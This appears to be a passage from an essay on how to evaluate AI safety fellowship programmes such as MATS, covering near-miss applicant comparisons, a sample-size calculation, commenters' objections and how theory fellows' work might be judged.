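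The comparison is fair only if differences between scores near the cutoff are mostly noise, which seems likely. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. In an analysis of three MATS cohorts, the information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows.

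MATS has no single admissions cutoff, because mentors rank the applicants to their own streams, but the people on its summer 2026 waiting list would make a natural comparison group. Some may later have received places. Others will apply again, since about 26% of that round's applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship. Comparing the waiting list with the fellows would therefore measure the effect of getting into that round, which is smaller than the effect of doing any fellowship at all.

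Suppose that 80% of accepted applicants and 60% of those who just missed work in AI safety 18 months later. The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. This gives 79 people in each group. If 70% of the near-misses had reached the same point, the study would need about 290 in each. MATS could detect the larger difference with one or two cohorts. Agent foundations could not. If it had 24 supervised places a year and a third of the fellows were close to the cut, it would take ten years to find 79 of them. Programmes could pool their applicants, but would then learn little about any one of them.

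Comparing applicants near the cut also doesn't directly measure how much a programme helps its strongest fellows. In a comment on the audit, someone who works on another training programme said that their programme ran mainly for the best three of its 15 participants. Another commenter asked whether a few exceptional people might account for most of a programme's impact. Thomas-Walters answered that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference near the cut. She may be right that the best applicants would enter the field anyway, but a brilliant theorist could still lose years to a bad definition that a mentor would have caught.

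Kidd, responding to the audit, said that MATS mainly tries to speed people into AI safety careers and does not expect to change the direction of each one. Researchers could also test this by comparing how long each group took to find a first job. He added that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published its findings.

Another commenter suggested choosing some fellows by lottery from the strongest applicants, which would give better evidence. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, and that every cohort matters because human-level AI may be a few years away. These objections carry some weight against a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants.

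A theory programme would also need a different measure of success. After 18 months many theorists have no result, and by the usual definition a fellow who has given up theory for experiments still counts as a success. Organisers could wait three years, then ask a few senior theorists to read one piece of work by each fellow and each near-miss, without saying who had been a fellow. With eight people in each group and two hours per piece, each reader would spend 32 hours, about half the time Demski offers four fellows over a whole cohort. In a field this small, the readers would probably recognise some of the writers, so organisers would have to find a few readers from neighbouring parts of mathematics.
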